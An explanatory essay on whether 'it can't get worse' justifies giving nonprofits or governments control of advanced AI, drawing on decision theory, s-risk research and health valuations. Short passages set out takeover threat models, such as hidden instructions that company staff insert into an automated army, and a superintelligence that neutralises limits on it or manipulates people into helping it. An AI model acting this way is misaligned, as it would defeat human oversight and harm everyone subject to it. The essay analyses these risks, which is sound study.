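# Is "it can't get worse" a valid argument for giving nonprofits or governments control of advanced AI?

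## Who might control advanced AI, and where the argument appears

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It ranges up to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Much of the literature also uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually refers to the lower part of this range. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building such systems, defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks) at or above the level of the most capable humans. A chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else is not AGI under this definition.

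A few companies build the most capable AI systems today, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some people who distrust these companies would accept control by a nonprofit or a government instead, arguing that it could not be worse. Whether this argument is valid depends on what it means to control advanced AI, who could do so, and how badly each could use it.

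### Why control could mean power over everyone else

The controller of an advanced AI is the person or body that decides what developers build it to do, what people use it for and what it may not do. For most products, this power is modest. Advanced AI may be different because it could do the work of people the powerful have always needed, such as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders.

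*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a military and an economic route from AI to concentrated power. An automated army obeys whoever commands its AI systems. A foreign enemy could gain that command through a cyber-attack, which is especially attractive because the attacker takes over the army as well as disabling it. Staff at the company that builds the army could insert hidden instructions, and leaders already in office could use the army against their own constitution in a "self-coup". On the economic route, very fast AI-driven growth concentrates wealth among a smaller share of people, companies or countries. A company or country at the frontier could then make a temporary lead permanent, for instance by filing an unprecedented number of patents or by shaping regulation in its own favour. Such permanent dominance would be a lock-in, a state of affairs that later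 people can no longer change.

The same reasoning goes further with superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility of "snap coups", since whoever controlled such a system could subvert any existing political or military authority. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whose work on AI-enabled coups the paper cites, describe the most extreme case, in which one person has access to millions of superintelligent systems that all help them seize power. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a decisive advantage for one state could replace international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy under that state.

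These arguments concern systems that nobody has built yet, and they are incomplete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That explanation is needed whether the controller is public or private. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts less individual agency and more concentrated control whether power gathers in companies or in states. Transferring power from a company to a state would reduce the danger only if the state faced stronger checks or had better aims.

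### Control, ownership, regulation and operation

People can own an AI company, regulate it or operate its systems without being the controller.

Ownership gives a claim on profits and often, but not always, a vote. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes small non-voting stakes that governments could take in AI firms in return for public computing power, contracts or energy support. The public would share in the gains while the firm's managers kept deciding what to build. When shares carry votes, the amount of control they give depends on the voting rules. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which proposes AGI companies with shareholders all over the world, gives an example with three classes of share that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, so a thousand shares of the lowest class would carry only as many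 votes as one share of the highest. Control can also come with very little ownership. The US government holds a "golden share" in the steelmaker U.S. Steel that gives it unusual power over the company's operations, as Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) notes with disapproval.

Regulators set limits, and somebody else makes the decisions within them. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposes an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency. For any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Developers would still choose what to build. However, the line between regulation and control is not sharp. In Bostrom's scheme, the host government could halt work on more advanced models until the company met its safety standards,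 and a regulator with that power controls at least what an AI may not do.

Day-to-day operation means running a system for particular tasks. In early 2026 OpenAI agreed that the US Department of War could use its models in classified military networks "for all lawful purposes". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept the right to build in technical limits, including software that screens the military's prompts and refuses those that might cross the company's red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, was asked whether such contracts would oblige the company to give the department access to an AGI. She said no and added, "We control which models we deploy", according to an account relayed in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.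 By that description, the military operates the models and OpenAI controls them. It is less certain how long this arrangement would survive a determined government. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI observed that the department can change its own policies on autonomous weapons whenever it wants. OpenAI has also published only part of the contract.

### The possible controllers

Five kinds of human controller appear in the literature, along with the possibility that no human is in control.

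- Competing companies: several firms develop advanced AI and each decides about its own models, roughly as now. Bostrom notes that competition limits how far any one firm can shape the effects of AGI. It also weakens restraint, because a firm that declines to sell a harmful but profitable product may see a rival sell it.
- One company: a single firm pulls ahead or buys up the others. Bostrom sketches how governments could bring this about on purpose, with subsidies, restrictions on competitors' access to chips and a waiver of antitrust law.
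- A nonprofit: an organisation with a stated mission and no shareholders to whom it distributes profits. OpenAI began as one. Some proposals would accept a public benefit corporation instead, but that is a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter.
- A national government: the usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2025, Bostrom wrote, no national government was running an AGI effort at the frontier, at least as far as the public knew.
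- An international body: proposals take as their models CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, and Intelsat, which governments created to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers Intelsat because the main uses of AGI will probably be commercial, and not military or scientific. Bostrom doubts that international organisations, which are often slow, could run a competitive project.
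- No human at all: a misaligned AI, which is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, becomes capable enough that nobody's decisions settle what it does.

No one proposes putting a misaligned AI in control, but it could happen under any of the human controllers, because a government or nonprofit that took over an AI project would also take over its unsolved technical problems. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) divides these into the control problem (whether humans could contain or switch off a system more capable than themselves) and the alignment problem (whether its goals would remain consistent with human values). Licences, liability and sanctions all depend on the state being able to compel obedience, but a superintelligence might predict and neutralise any attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into helping it. Aguirre thinks the present course naturally ends in the loss of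 human control, and writes that AGI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". Many other researchers are less sure. Aguirre adds that many of the dangers would remain even if developers solved alignment, since a reliably obedient AI does whatever its controller wants.

### The argument and its relatives

The argument is that the present controllers of advanced AI are so bad, or the future under them so dangerous, that no other controller could do worse, and that a nonprofit or a government should therefore take control.

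A handover is a transfer of control over advanced AI from its present controllers to a nonprofit or a government. People make the "it can't get worse" argument for a handover informally, in conversation and in comment threads. It has no standard text, and no prominent writer or politician appears to have defended it explicitly. Similar arguments are easier to find, especially in the 2026 debate over nationalisation, in which a state takes a company into public ownership.

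The American journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column of 30 October for the news site Zeteo, describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Many readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out, partly because France had paid its industrialists generously when it nationalised their firms in the 1980s. On 2 November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) clarified that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president oblige businesses to accept government contracts for critical goods.

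Most of Ackerman's reasons concern the people now in charge. Anthropic supports a draft bill under which regulators would block the release of a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and he reads the threshold as permission for any smaller harm. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also notes that OpenAI's board briefly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid in his communications".

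This resembles "it can't get worse" in tone, but the argument is different. Ackerman calls AI "a sovereignty question" that the people must win, which is a claim about who has the right to decide. A people can have the right to control something and still use it badly. His evidence supports the view that the companies are unfit, but it doesn't show how a government would compare. Hubinger's figure in particular is a probability of danger from the technology, which a new owner could raise or lower. Ackerman's case requires that public control be better or more legitimate, and he seems to believe it would be.

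The other much-quoted remark came from Altman himself. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, he took questions from the public on the social network X, many of them about nationalisation. He replied that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think this very likely on the current trajectory. The claim is tentative, and another answer he gave that day, also reported by Kahn, shows that he did not believe a government could do no worse. He said that he was terrified of a world in which AI companies acted as if they had more power than the government, and that he would also be terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

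The setting also affects how much weight to give the remark. Altman was defending a contract that had raised concerns among his own employees. OpenAI had announced it only hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing similar terms. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), the belief that a democratically elected government outranks unelected private companies is at the core of his outlook. That is again a view about legitimacy, and it would apply even to an elected government that managed AI poorly.

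Other advocates of public control also claim it would be better, and some give more detail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the state should step in if the companies fail financially. Research would then go to something like national laboratories under congressional oversight, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities. They consider returning OpenAI to its nonprofit form and judge public ownership "a better outcome for society" because democratic oversight could make the models more open and more responsive to the public. They also mention that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

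Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a public fund. People's Policy Project (2026) lists his three main reasons: compensation for everyone whose writing and art the companies used to train their models, a public share in the profits, and voting rights that the government could use to steer decisions in a "pro-social" direction. The case for this plan, too, rests on expected gains. The plan would also transfer a good part of the control over the companies, since it includes board seats and a power to block decisions.

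An older forum post, *Should we nationalize AI development*, asks whether the United States should ban private work on the largest models and hire the researchers into a single agency. The aim was to get everyone on the same team, which is an argument about the harm of racing and would apply even if every company were well run. Some online commenters distrust the companies' chief executives but would still rather see AGI in their hands than in those of the government of the day.

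## The argument's premises and four readings of "can't be worse"

In conversation, "it can't get worse" is a single sentence. With the unspoken steps written in, the argument looks like this:

1. The baseline is already as bad as anything could be.
2. So no result of the handover would be worse than the baseline.
3. The handover costs nothing else.
4. So people should accept the handover.

The baseline is what would happen without the handover. For now, assume that this means continued control by the companies.

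Philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. "All fish can fly, a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly" is valid, although its first premise is false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. Someone can therefore agree that the companies are heading for disaster and still deny that a handover follows from this.

Step 2 follows from step 1 only if step 1 means that the baseline is certain and that no possible outcome is worse. People who fear advanced AI rarely claim certainty. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for human extinction, or one several times as high, still thinks that humanity may survive, and a new controller could make survival less likely. The claim that the companies might destroy everything therefore doesn't support step 2, though a claim that they certainly will could.

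Whether the argument needs step 3 depends on what step 1 covers. If the baseline is the worst possible in every respect from today onwards, nothing could make things worse and step 3 is redundant. But step 1 is more believable as a claim about how things end, which leaves something to lose before then. Someone who expects extinction in ten years still has those ten years, and a handover that started a war or wrecked the economy next year would spoil most of them.

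### Why the premises permit a handover without recommending it

Even if steps 1 to 3 are all true, step 4 doesn't follow, because the handover might change nothing. If the companies and a government would certainly bring about the same worst possible outcome, neither accepting nor refusing the handover would be a mistake. Similarly, a dying patient has no reason to take a free and harmless pill that cannot work. The argument needs the further premise that the handover has some chance of producing a better result.

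Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for believing in God has the same gap. He thought reason could not settle whether God exists, so he compared the results of betting each way: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pascal's Wager*, by Alan Hájek, follows Edward McClennen in presenting this first version of the wager as a table.

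| | If God exists | If there is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | Everything gained | No change |
| Bet against God | Misery | No change |

The argument about AI has the same structure, with the floor in place of "no change".

| | New controller would do better | New controller would do no better |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Some improvement | Floor |
| No handover | Floor | Floor |

In both tables the top row is never worse than the bottom row and is better in one column. Hájek points out that this settles the choice only if the better column has some chance of being the true one. A strict atheist gives God's existence a probability of zero and so has no reason to wager. The counterpart in the AI debate is someone who thinks nobody could keep a superintelligence under control. For that person, it makes no difference which organisation builds it, and a handover would help only if the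 new controller might decide not to build it.

Being sure that a government would do no better is different from having no idea whether it would. Hájek accepts in the encyclopedia that Pascal's first argument is apparently valid for someone who assigns no probability at all to God's existence. But in *Blaise and Bayes* (2012), he strengthens McClennen's version of the argument in two ways that fit Pascal's text and argues that it is still invalid. An advocate of a handover would do better to say outright that improvement is possible and explain why.

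Pascal also imagined an opponent who replies, "I may perhaps wager too much." The opponent worries that a believer gives something up, such as the pleasures of a worldly life, and gets nothing in return if God does not exist. The two entries in the right-hand column would then differ, with the believer worse off than the nonbeliever. This is an objection to the counterpart of step 3.

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager, the "many Gods" objection, also applies to this argument. Pascal considered only one God, but other possible gods might offer the same infinite reward for believing in them, and his reasoning gives no way to choose among them. Steps 1 to 3 likewise apply to any new controller: if nothing could be worse than the baseline, then a rival company, a military junta or a stranger picked by lottery could do no worse either. Adding "and it might do better" rules out few candidates,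 since almost anyone might. To favour a nonprofit or a government in particular, an advocate has to compare its chance of improving on the baseline with the other candidates' chances.

### Four things "can't be worse" could mean

Few people know for certain what either controller would do, so the comparison is usually between two ranges of outcomes, each outcome with its own probability. "The new controller can't be worse" then has at least four possible meanings. From the strongest to the weakest, they are:

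- Superdominance: the new controller's worst outcome is at least as good as the baseline's best.
- Dominance: the new controller does at least as well as the baseline in every state of the world.
- Stochastic dominance: for every level of badness, the chance of doing that badly or worse is no higher under the new controller.
- Higher expectation: the new controller does better on average, after weighting each outcome by its probability.

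The full definitions of the first three also require the new controller to do strictly better somewhere. The phrase "can't be worse" omits this requirement, so steps 1 to 3 permit the transfer of control without giving a reason for it. If values are finite and the improvement has a probability above zero, each relation on the list implies the ones below it but not the ones above it.

Hájek illustrates superdominance with a magician's coin that may be fair, biased or two-headed. A correct bet wins $1, and anyone who bets on heads gets an extra $1 however the coin lands. Betting on heads therefore pays $1 or $2, and betting on tails pays $0 or $1. The worst result of betting on heads equals the best result of betting on tails, so a player can choose heads without knowing anything about the coin.

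This standard is very hard for a handover to meet. If the companies have even a small chance of bringing about a good future, the new controller would have to guarantee one at least as good. The only easy way to meet the standard is to assume that the companies have no such chance. Step 1 makes this assumption. If the worst possible outcome is certain under the companies, it is also the best they can achieve, so any handover would meet the standard.

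Dominance requires less, since it compares the two controllers only within the same state of the world, meaning a way things might be that does not depend on the choice. Suppose that solving alignment is either easy or hard. If it is hard, either the companies or a government would lose control of their AI, and everyone would die. If it is easy, the companies would produce a tolerable future and a government would produce a better one. The government then dominates, even though its worst outcome, extinction, is far worse than the companies' best.

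This kind of reasoning can fail when the chance of survival depends on who controls AI. For example, someone might argue that if AI will kill everyone, it makes no difference who is in charge, and if it won't, a government would be better, so a government is the better choice. This treats the chance of survival as the same whoever is in charge. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, survival under the companies 80 and survival under a government 100. If the chance of extinction is 50% under the companies and 70% under a government, the expected value is 40 under the companies and only 30 under a government, even though the government looked at least as good in both cases.

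Stochastic dominance compares only the overall chances of each outcome, ignoring the circumstances in which it occurs. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives the example of two tickets for a fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. Neither pays anything otherwise. The Tails ticket does not dominate circumstance by circumstance, because its holder does worse if the coin lands heads. But it stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, and any sensible person would take it, because both tickets have the same chance of paying at least $1 and only the Tails ticket can pay $2.

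Tarsney describes the rule against choosing a stochastically dominated option as almost entirely uncontroversial, and the best-known rivals to expected utility theory also keep it. The dominant option is at least as likely as the dominated one to reach any given level of value. An advocate of a handover who could establish stochastic dominance would therefore have a very strong case. The advocate could admit that a government would fail in some situations where the companies would have succeeded, as long as the government's overall chance of doing that badly or worse was no higher than the companies'.

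Higher expectation is much weaker, because a gain in one part of the range can make up for a loss in another. Hájek uses a game that costs $1 to enter and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads. The player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind, for an expected gain of 50 cents, so it makes sense to play. But half of all players lose a dollar, so it would be wrong to say that the game can't leave you worse off.

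### An invented example with three outcomes

The invented figures below illustrate how these readings differ. "Lasting tyranny" means oppressive rule over all or most of humanity that its subjects cannot end. The example ranks it as worse than extinction, which is a disputed judgement.

| Outcome | Value | Probability under companies | Probability under a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting tyranny | −100 | 0% | 10% |
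| Extinction | 0 | 50% | 30% |
| Good future | 100 | 50% | 60% |

The expected value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50 for the companies and 0.1 × (−100) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 100 = 50 for the government. Someone who goes by expected value alone could choose either.

Control by the government carries a higher chance of tyranny than control by the companies (10% versus zero) but a lower chance of extinction or something worse (40% versus 50%), so neither controller stochastically dominates the other. Dominance and superdominance both imply stochastic dominance, so neither of those holds either. "It can't get worse" is therefore false on all three readings, and so is the opposite claim that a government can't be an improvement.

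If extinction is instead certain under the companies and the government's figures stay the same, the companies' expected value falls to 0 and the government's is still 50. The government's higher expected value is a powerful argument for the handover, and many people who say "it can't get worse" may have something like it in mind. Their slogan is still false, because the government brings a 10% risk of tyranny, which the example ranks below extinction. Someone who thinks tyranny is no worse than extinction would value it at 0 or more, and the government would then superdominate.

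Options with equal expectations need not be equally attractive. People often justify maximising expectation on the grounds that the average result approaches it over many repetitions, but a handover may happen only once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek notes that expectation is a poorer guide to a single choice when the possible results lie far apart, because the actual result may be much worse than the average. In the original example, the government's outcomes are more spread out than the companies' (a standard deviation of about 67 against 50). A cautious person could therefore prefer the companies, though someone more worried about extinction could prefer the government.

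Tarsney would permit either choice for a different reason. He proposes that an option is permissible whenever no alternative stochastically dominates it. Taken alone, this rule is very lax. It would even let someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. It would also permit choosing the companies if extinction under them were certain, because government control carries a risk of tyranny and so doesn't stochastically dominate. Tarsney replies that people who care about the total value in the world are also very uncertain how much value the world contains apart from their choice. He shows that, under certain conditions, enough of this uncertainty makes the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. This happens less readily when that option's advantage depends on a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss.

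### Two controllers with the same worst case

People sometimes defend a handover by comparing only the worst cases, arguing that a government might establish a tyranny but so might a company. Suppose the chance of lasting tyranny is 1% under the companies and 20% under a government, with a good future otherwise. The worst outcome is the same under both, but it is twenty times as likely under the government. With the values from the example, the expected value is 98 under the companies and 60 under the government. The handover would therefore be a serious mistake even though its worst case is no worse.

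Maximin is a rule for choosing by worst cases alone. Rawls (1999) explains in *A Theory of Justice* that people who follow it rank the alternatives by their worst possible outcomes and adopt the one whose worst outcome is best. One of his tables shows the results of three decisions under three circumstances. The first decision's results range from a loss of $700 to a gain of $1,200, the second's from a loss of $800 to a gain of $1,400, and the third's from a gain of $500 to a gain of $800. Maximin selects the third because its worst result is a gain of $500, while the others could lose money. If the three circumstances were equally likely, the third would also be best on average, at about $633 against $433 for each of the others. But maximin would still select the third if it were almost certain that the circumstance would be the one in which the second pays $1,400 and the third only $800.

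Maximin gives the argument little support. If the baseline is the floor and the new controller might also end there, the two options tie. The rule favours the handover only if even the new controller's worst outcome is above the floor, and steps 1 to 3 do not establish that. In the three-outcome example, the rule counts against the handover even if the companies make extinction certain. A strict follower would accept that extinction and give up a 60% chance of a good future to avoid a 10% risk of tyranny.

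The economist John Harsanyi objected to maximin for this kind of result. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, asks the reader to imagine living in New York with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Death is worse than a dull job, so maximin requires you to stay in New York however safe flying is and however much you want the other job. Harsanyi adds that someone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street. He considers it irrational to let a possible misfortune settle a decision regardless of how unlikely it is. He concedes that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where maximising expected utility gives the same or nearly the same results.

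Rawls used maximin in a thought experiment in which people choose the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He wrote that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". In his example, one option yields either 0 or *n*, and another yields either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always favours the second, because its worst outcome, 1/*n*, is more than 0. When *n* is 1,000, a person who follows the rule gives up a chance of getting 1,000 to guarantee at least a thousandth. Rawls replied that such extreme cases do not arise when people choose the basic structure of a society.

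Rawls thought that three features of a situation make maximin plausible: the people choosing have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, they care very little about gains beyond the minimum the rule secures, and the alternatives they reject could lead to results they could hardly accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* adds that, for Rawls, the choice is extremely serious and impossible to repeat or revise.

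A decision about who controls advanced AI has some of these features, since we can't estimate the probabilities reliably, the stakes are enormous and the choice might be irreversible, but it lacks the second. Rawls's rule makes sense when one option guarantees an acceptable minimum, such as a society that protects everyone's basic liberties, and the others put it at risk. Neither the companies nor a government can guarantee an acceptable minimum for advanced AI, and someone who believes step 1 thinks the companies guarantee an unacceptable outcome. We also have strong reason to care about gains above the worst case, since they include the survival of humanity.

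According to *Original Position Arguments*, Harsanyi handled complete ignorance by giving every outcome the same probability and then maximising expected utility. If tyranny, extinction and a good future each have a one-in-three chance under both controllers, expected utility is 0 under both. The handover is again permissible, but again nobody has a reason to choose it.

Even that tie depends on how someone lists the outcomes. Suppose a critic of governments counts rule by a dictator and rule by a party as two equally bad outcomes. The government now has four outcomes, each with a probability of one in four. Two of them are tyrannies, so its expectation falls to −25, although the critic has learned nothing new about governments. Hájek makes a similar objection to Pascal, who at one point treated God's existence as a fifty-fifty bet. A lottery ticket also has two possible outcomes, winning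 and losing, but they aren't equally likely.

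## Whether any outcome counts as the worst possible

Step 1 of the argument is that no possible outcome is worse than the baseline. People who say that things can't get worse usually take the baseline to be either a world run by a few AI companies or human extinction.

### Rule by a few companies

A world run by a few companies could be very bad. The companies might spy on everyone, pay no tax and leave most people without work or influence. But people would still be alive, and many of their lives would have something good in them. They could still change things, for instance by electing a government that breaks up the companies. The same world without elections, or with prison camps, would be worse.

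A defender might answer that the companies' rule would become permanent. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that people living just after an AI-enabled totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent, even if it seemed very likely to last. Any chance of its ending would make it better than an otherwise identical regime with no such chance. Even among permanent regimes, one that keeps its subjects poor and powerless forever is less bad than one that also tortures them forever.

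### Extinction and fates worse than extinction

Extinction is a more serious candidate, because it leaves nobody to recover from it. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) reports that most earlier work on superintelligence treated extinction as the worst case. Sotala and Gloor disagree. They note that many people think some fates are worse than death, such as long torture with no hope of rescue, followed by death, and they argue that a civilisation could suffer a comparable fate.

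Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. To compare s-risks with extinction, they extend a chart by Bostrom that classifies risks by scope (how many people they affect) and severity. Bostrom included a "hellish" level of severity beyond death but gave no concrete outcomes for it, so Sotala and Gloor add some.

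| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death | Extended torture, then death |

Not every s-risk is worse than extinction. Suppose a future civilisation has a trillion people and 1% of them live in hellish conditions. That is ten billion people in agony, more than are alive today, but the other 990 billion might be happy. Sotala and Gloor call this an astronomical suffering outcome, and they accept that it would still be better than extinction on many moral views.

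In a clearer case, Sotala and Gloor score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and no life at all as 0. If 60% of people are mostly unhappy and 40% mostly happy, the total is below zero, which is worse than if nobody existed. Later generations might make up for a bad period like this, but nothing can if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across everyone who will ever live. Sotala and Gloor say that even a classical utilitarian, who would accept a great deal of suffering for more happiness, would want to avoid that outcome under all circumstances.

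In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He distinguishes this from extinction and from a permanent collapse of civilisation. It also differs from an s-risk, though the two are sometimes mentioned together. A future with no value is as bad as extinction, and one with a little value is slightly better, so Ord's definition does not by itself show that anything is worse than extinction. A dystopia is worse only if the lives in it are bad enough to make its total value negative. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people at a very low level of welfare. On a simple sum of welfare, this is better than extinction if their lives are just worth living, but much worse if their lives are slightly worse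 than nothing and the population is large.

Another, simpler reason extinction can't be the worst possible outcome is that some ways of going extinct are worse than others. Everyone dying after twenty years of torture is worse than everyone dying painlessly tonight, even for someone who thinks any kind of survival would be better than either.

### Why badness may have no lower limit

How bad suffering is seems to depend on how many suffer, for how long and how intensely. For any outcome proposed as the worst possible, we can imagine a worse one with one more victim, one more day or a little more pain. If badness is proportional to each of these three factors, doubling all three makes an outcome eight times as bad.

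Physics may limit how bad an outcome can get, since only so much matter and energy is within reach and, as Greaves notes, the universe will eventually be unable to support life. But that limit is extremely far from our current situation. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. The worst physically possible outcome would be something like all those minds suffering as much as possible for as long as possible. Nobody who says that AI companies have brought us to the worst possible outcome means anything like that.

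Estimates this large assume that computers can run minds that suffer. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) ranks AI suffering as the most significant of four major risks because AI populations could be very large and could suffer severely. In scenarios where AI is not conscious, it rates the risk as low but does not rule it out. Sotala and Gloor describe the conditions for consciousness and suffering as an unresolved problem. If only living creatures can suffer, the worst physically possible outcome is much less bad, but still far worse than extinction. Humans and animals can already have lives full of pain, and future technology might produce mental states worse than any our biology now allows.

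A floor is the worst *possible* outcome, so it matters whether these outcomes could happen. Sotala and Gloor describe several ways they might. A superintelligence might build worker programs that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to guide behaviour. It might run simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, experiment on them and then delete them. People could also cause such suffering, for example by keeping criminals alive indefinitely to punish them. Competition might lead to suffering that nobody wanted, if anxious minds worked harder than contented ones.

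Some people think that each further victim matters less than the one before. Suppose the total badness is 1/2 for one victim, 2/3 for two, 3/4 for three and so on. The total gets closer to 1 with each victim but never reaches it. Badness then has a limit, but there is still no worst number of victims, because one more would always be worse.

### Health states that the public rates below death

Health economists have studied whether people consider some conditions worse than death. One of their main tools is the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 3,125 (5^5) possible states of health. A "value set" assigns each state a score. According to *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), from ISPOR, a professional society for health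 economics, 1 means full health and 0 is equivalent to death, so a negative score means worse than death.

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest British scores, based on interviews with a representative sample of 1,200 adults between January and September 2023. The interviews covered 102 of the 3,125 states, and scores for the rest come from a statistical model. Each participant valued ten states by "time trade-off", which measures how many years of life someone would give up to avoid poor health. If ten years in some state seem as good as seven years in full health, the state scores 0.7.

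When a participant considers a state worse than death, the interviewers use a variant that *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* calls "lead time" trade-off. It puts some years of full health before the bad ones, so that the participant has healthy years to give up. Suppose they consider ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state only as good as four healthy years followed by death. They would give up six healthy years to avoid ten bad ones, so the state scores −6/10, or −0.6.

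The worst state, with extreme problems in all five areas, scored −0.567, so ten years in it would cancel more than five and a half years of full health. The worst state scored −0.594 in the previous British value set, from the 1990s. Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, give a median of 0.336 for the new scores, so more than half of the states are rated better than death.

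It is less clear how far below death the worst state is. Biz and colleagues mention an earlier proposal for England that put it at only −0.285, and *Predicting EQ-5D-5L crosswalk from the PROMIS-29 profile* lists older figures of −0.530 for France and −0.205 for Germany. But all three are negative, which means worse than death. *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, notes that setting death at 0 is a convention, but a different zero would not change the order, so the worst states would still be below death.

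The scores also affect decisions about which treatments to fund. NICE, which advises the English health service on those decisions, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association.

These results are limited evidence about humanity as a whole. Most participants were imagining the states they rated, and people who live with a serious illness often rate their lives more highly than outsiders do. Sotala and Gloor also raise this problem, and reply that some people with severe conditions choose voluntary euthanasia in countries that allow it.

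A more important difference is that other people live on when one person dies, while extinction would kill everyone and prevent all later generations. You could prefer your own death to years in the worst state and still want humanity to survive if everyone were in that state, in the hope that someone would find a cure.

The judgement that being alive can be worse than being dead does carry over. Someone who accepts this about one life needs a reason to deny it about a world in which every life is like that and no cure will ever come. The interviews could not measure how bad such a world would be. A participant with ten healthy years to trade can give up no more than ten, so no state can score below −1. This limit comes from the method, so a state involving deliberate torture would also score −1, however much worse it was.

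### The case for extinction as nearly the worst outcome

Many people think that extinction is overwhelmingly bad because of all the people who would otherwise have lived. Greaves explains that this follows naturally from totalism, the view that a world's value, as far as welfare goes, is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that 10^14 potential lives are lost for each second that space colonisation is delayed. On this view, even a century of worldwide tyranny would be a small loss compared with losing the entire future, if humanity then recovered. A permanent tyranny would also be better than extinction if its subjects had lives worth living. A totalist can therefore consider most of the disasters people worry about better than extinction.

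But totalism also counts suffering. As Sotala and Gloor point out, classical utilitarians consider 10^20 miserable lives as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good. If the happy future has a value of 100 and extinction a value of 0, the miserable future has a value of −100, and extinction is only halfway between the two. A larger possible future makes extinction a greater loss, but it also makes the worst future worse by the same amount.

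On other moral views, extinction is less bad. Greaves mentions "person-affecting" views, on which it is unclear how bad it is if future people never exist, and views that give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness. Some people think early extinction would be good overall because of the harm humans do to animals. Greaves adds that people who don't consider extinction enormously bad would probably still count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

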